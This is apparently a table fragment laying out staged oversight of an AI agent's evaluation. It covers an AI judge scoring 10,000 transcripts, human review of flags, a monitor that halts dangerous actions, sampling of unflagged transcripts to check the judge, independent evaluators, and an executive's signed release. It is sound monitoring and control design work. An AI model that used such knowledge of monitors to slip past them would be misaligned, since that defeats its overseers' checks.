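| Routine scoring | Code checks the database; the judge scores all 10,000 transcripts | Reviewers read the 660 flags and decide before seeing the verdict (165 hours) | The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each criterion |
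| Severe or new cases | A monitor stops dangerous actions and alerts the person on call | A second reviewer reads the 40 serious flags (10 hours); dismissing one takes both reviewers | The full transcript and the system logs |
| Checking the judge | A program draws the random sample | Reviewers read 300 unflagged transcripts, mixed into the queue (75 hours); an expert reads 20 more with no criterion in mind (5 hours) | Fewer than four violations in the 300, and none of them severe |
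| Interpreting the total | A program calculates the rate and its interval | An evaluator who did not build the test writes down which claims it supports; an outside evaluator checks them | How people chose each transcript, what they found and what they left unread |
| Releasing the agent | Nothing | A named executive decides and signs | The interval, every serious failure, the unresolved cases and the outside evaluator's objections |
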